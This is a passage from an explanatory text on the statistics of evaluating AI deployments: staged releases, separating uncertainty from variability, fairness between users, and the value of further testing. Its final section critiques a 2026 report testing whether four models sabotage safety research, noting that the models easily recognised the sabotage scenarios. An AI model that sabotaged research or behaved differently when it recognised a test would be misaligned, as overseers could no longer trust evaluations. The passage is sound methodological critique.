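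If every deployment of a version might share a flaw, repairing one deployment leaves the flaw in the others, and tests before release may not trigger it. A staged release limits the damage. In the example of a thousand deployments with a 1% chance of a common flaw, an operator who starts with ten can withdraw the version after at most ten have failed. The first stage has to run long enough for the flaw to appear, about 3,000 conversations if it affects one in 1,000, and someone has to check those conversations. Staging gives little protection against a flaw that appears only on a certain date or at full scale.

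An operator will often face all three problems at once and can combine these responses. The table for Set B would justify repairing deployment 10 now and testing more deployments before estimating how many others are like it.

### Does only the total matter?

Some decision theorists would object that the division is a modelling choice, as it is under Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen's definition. They would argue that a rational decision-maker needs only the probability of each outcome, so it shouldn't matter whether the 13% for a new deployment comes from ignorance or from real differences between deployments.

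The objection is right for a single decision about one deployment. If an operator must launch one product today, cannot test it first, and cares only whether its failure rate exceeds 5%, the 13% is the only number the operator needs. A two-dimensional analysis would help calculate that number, but the operator could then discard the rest.

The total is not enough when many outcomes are linked. If a company launches 100 deployments, the expected number above 5% is 13 in either case. If the company knew the share was 13% and the deployments were independent, the number would probably be between 8 and 19. When the share is uncertain, as in Set B, a reasonable range is about 2 to 30, so a repair team sized for 19 could be far too small. The joint probability of all 100 outcomes is enough to make the decision, but to calculate it the company has to know which part of the uncertainty the deployments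 share.

Fairness between users is another exception. Suppose 2% of each user's requests fail in one product, while in another every request fails for 2% of users. A randomly chosen user's next request has a 2% chance of failing in either product, but in the second the same people bear all the failures. If those people share a language or a disability, the operator may be treating them unlawfully. EPA lists fairness concerns caused by differences between individuals as a reason to do a probabilistic analysis.

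The value of further testing also depends on the source of the uncertainty. Suppose a launch earns $500,000 if it goes well and loses $1 million if it goes badly, with a 10% chance of going badly. The expected gain from launching is $350,000. If the 10% is the chance of a flaw that a test would reveal, the operator can test first and cancel if the flaw is there. This raises the expected gain to $450,000, so the test is worth up to $100,000. The test is worth nothing if the 10% reflects events that no test could predict.

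In this example, the differences between deployments are variability to a regulator, but they make the operator of one untested deployment unsure of that deployment's rate. 200 conversations would remove most of that uncertainty. The objection is right that the evaluator chooses the label, but the choice has to match what someone could learn before the decision.

### Checking a published evaluation

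A reader can judge most published evaluations with six questions. The table applies them to the UK AI Security Institute's 2026 report on research sabotage, by Souly and colleagues.

| Question | Answer for the sabotage report |
|---|---|
| What quantity does the evaluation estimate, and for which population? | Whether four models sabotage safety research in a simulated workplace resembling Claude Code |
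| How many independent units did the evaluators test at the level of the claim? | Four models and one simulated workplace |
| Can readers see the spread between units as well as the error in the average? | Not for sabotage, since no model had a confirmed case |
| If there were no failures, what is the upper limit, counted in units? | 53% of models, if the four were a random sample and the test was certain to reveal sabotage |
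| What evidence connects the test to real use? | A comparison with transcripts of the institute's own staff using Claude Code |
| Which decision does the result support? | Treating the four models as having passed this particular test |

The report does best at connecting its results to real use, a connection many evaluations just assume. But the models easily recognised the sabotage scenarios, so the evidence is strongest for tasks that did not involve sabotage.

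The 53% comes from the formula for clean deployments, with four models in place of ten deployments. Four clean results cannot rule out a share that large, but the figure is not an estimate that half of all models commit sabotage. The four models were also not a random sample, since at least two came from the same developer. The evidence about other workplaces is weaker still, because a single clean workplace leaves an upper limit of 95% on the share in which sabotage would occur. More runs in the same workplace would improve the evidence about these four models there, but a claim about AI coding assistants in general would need more workplaces and more models.
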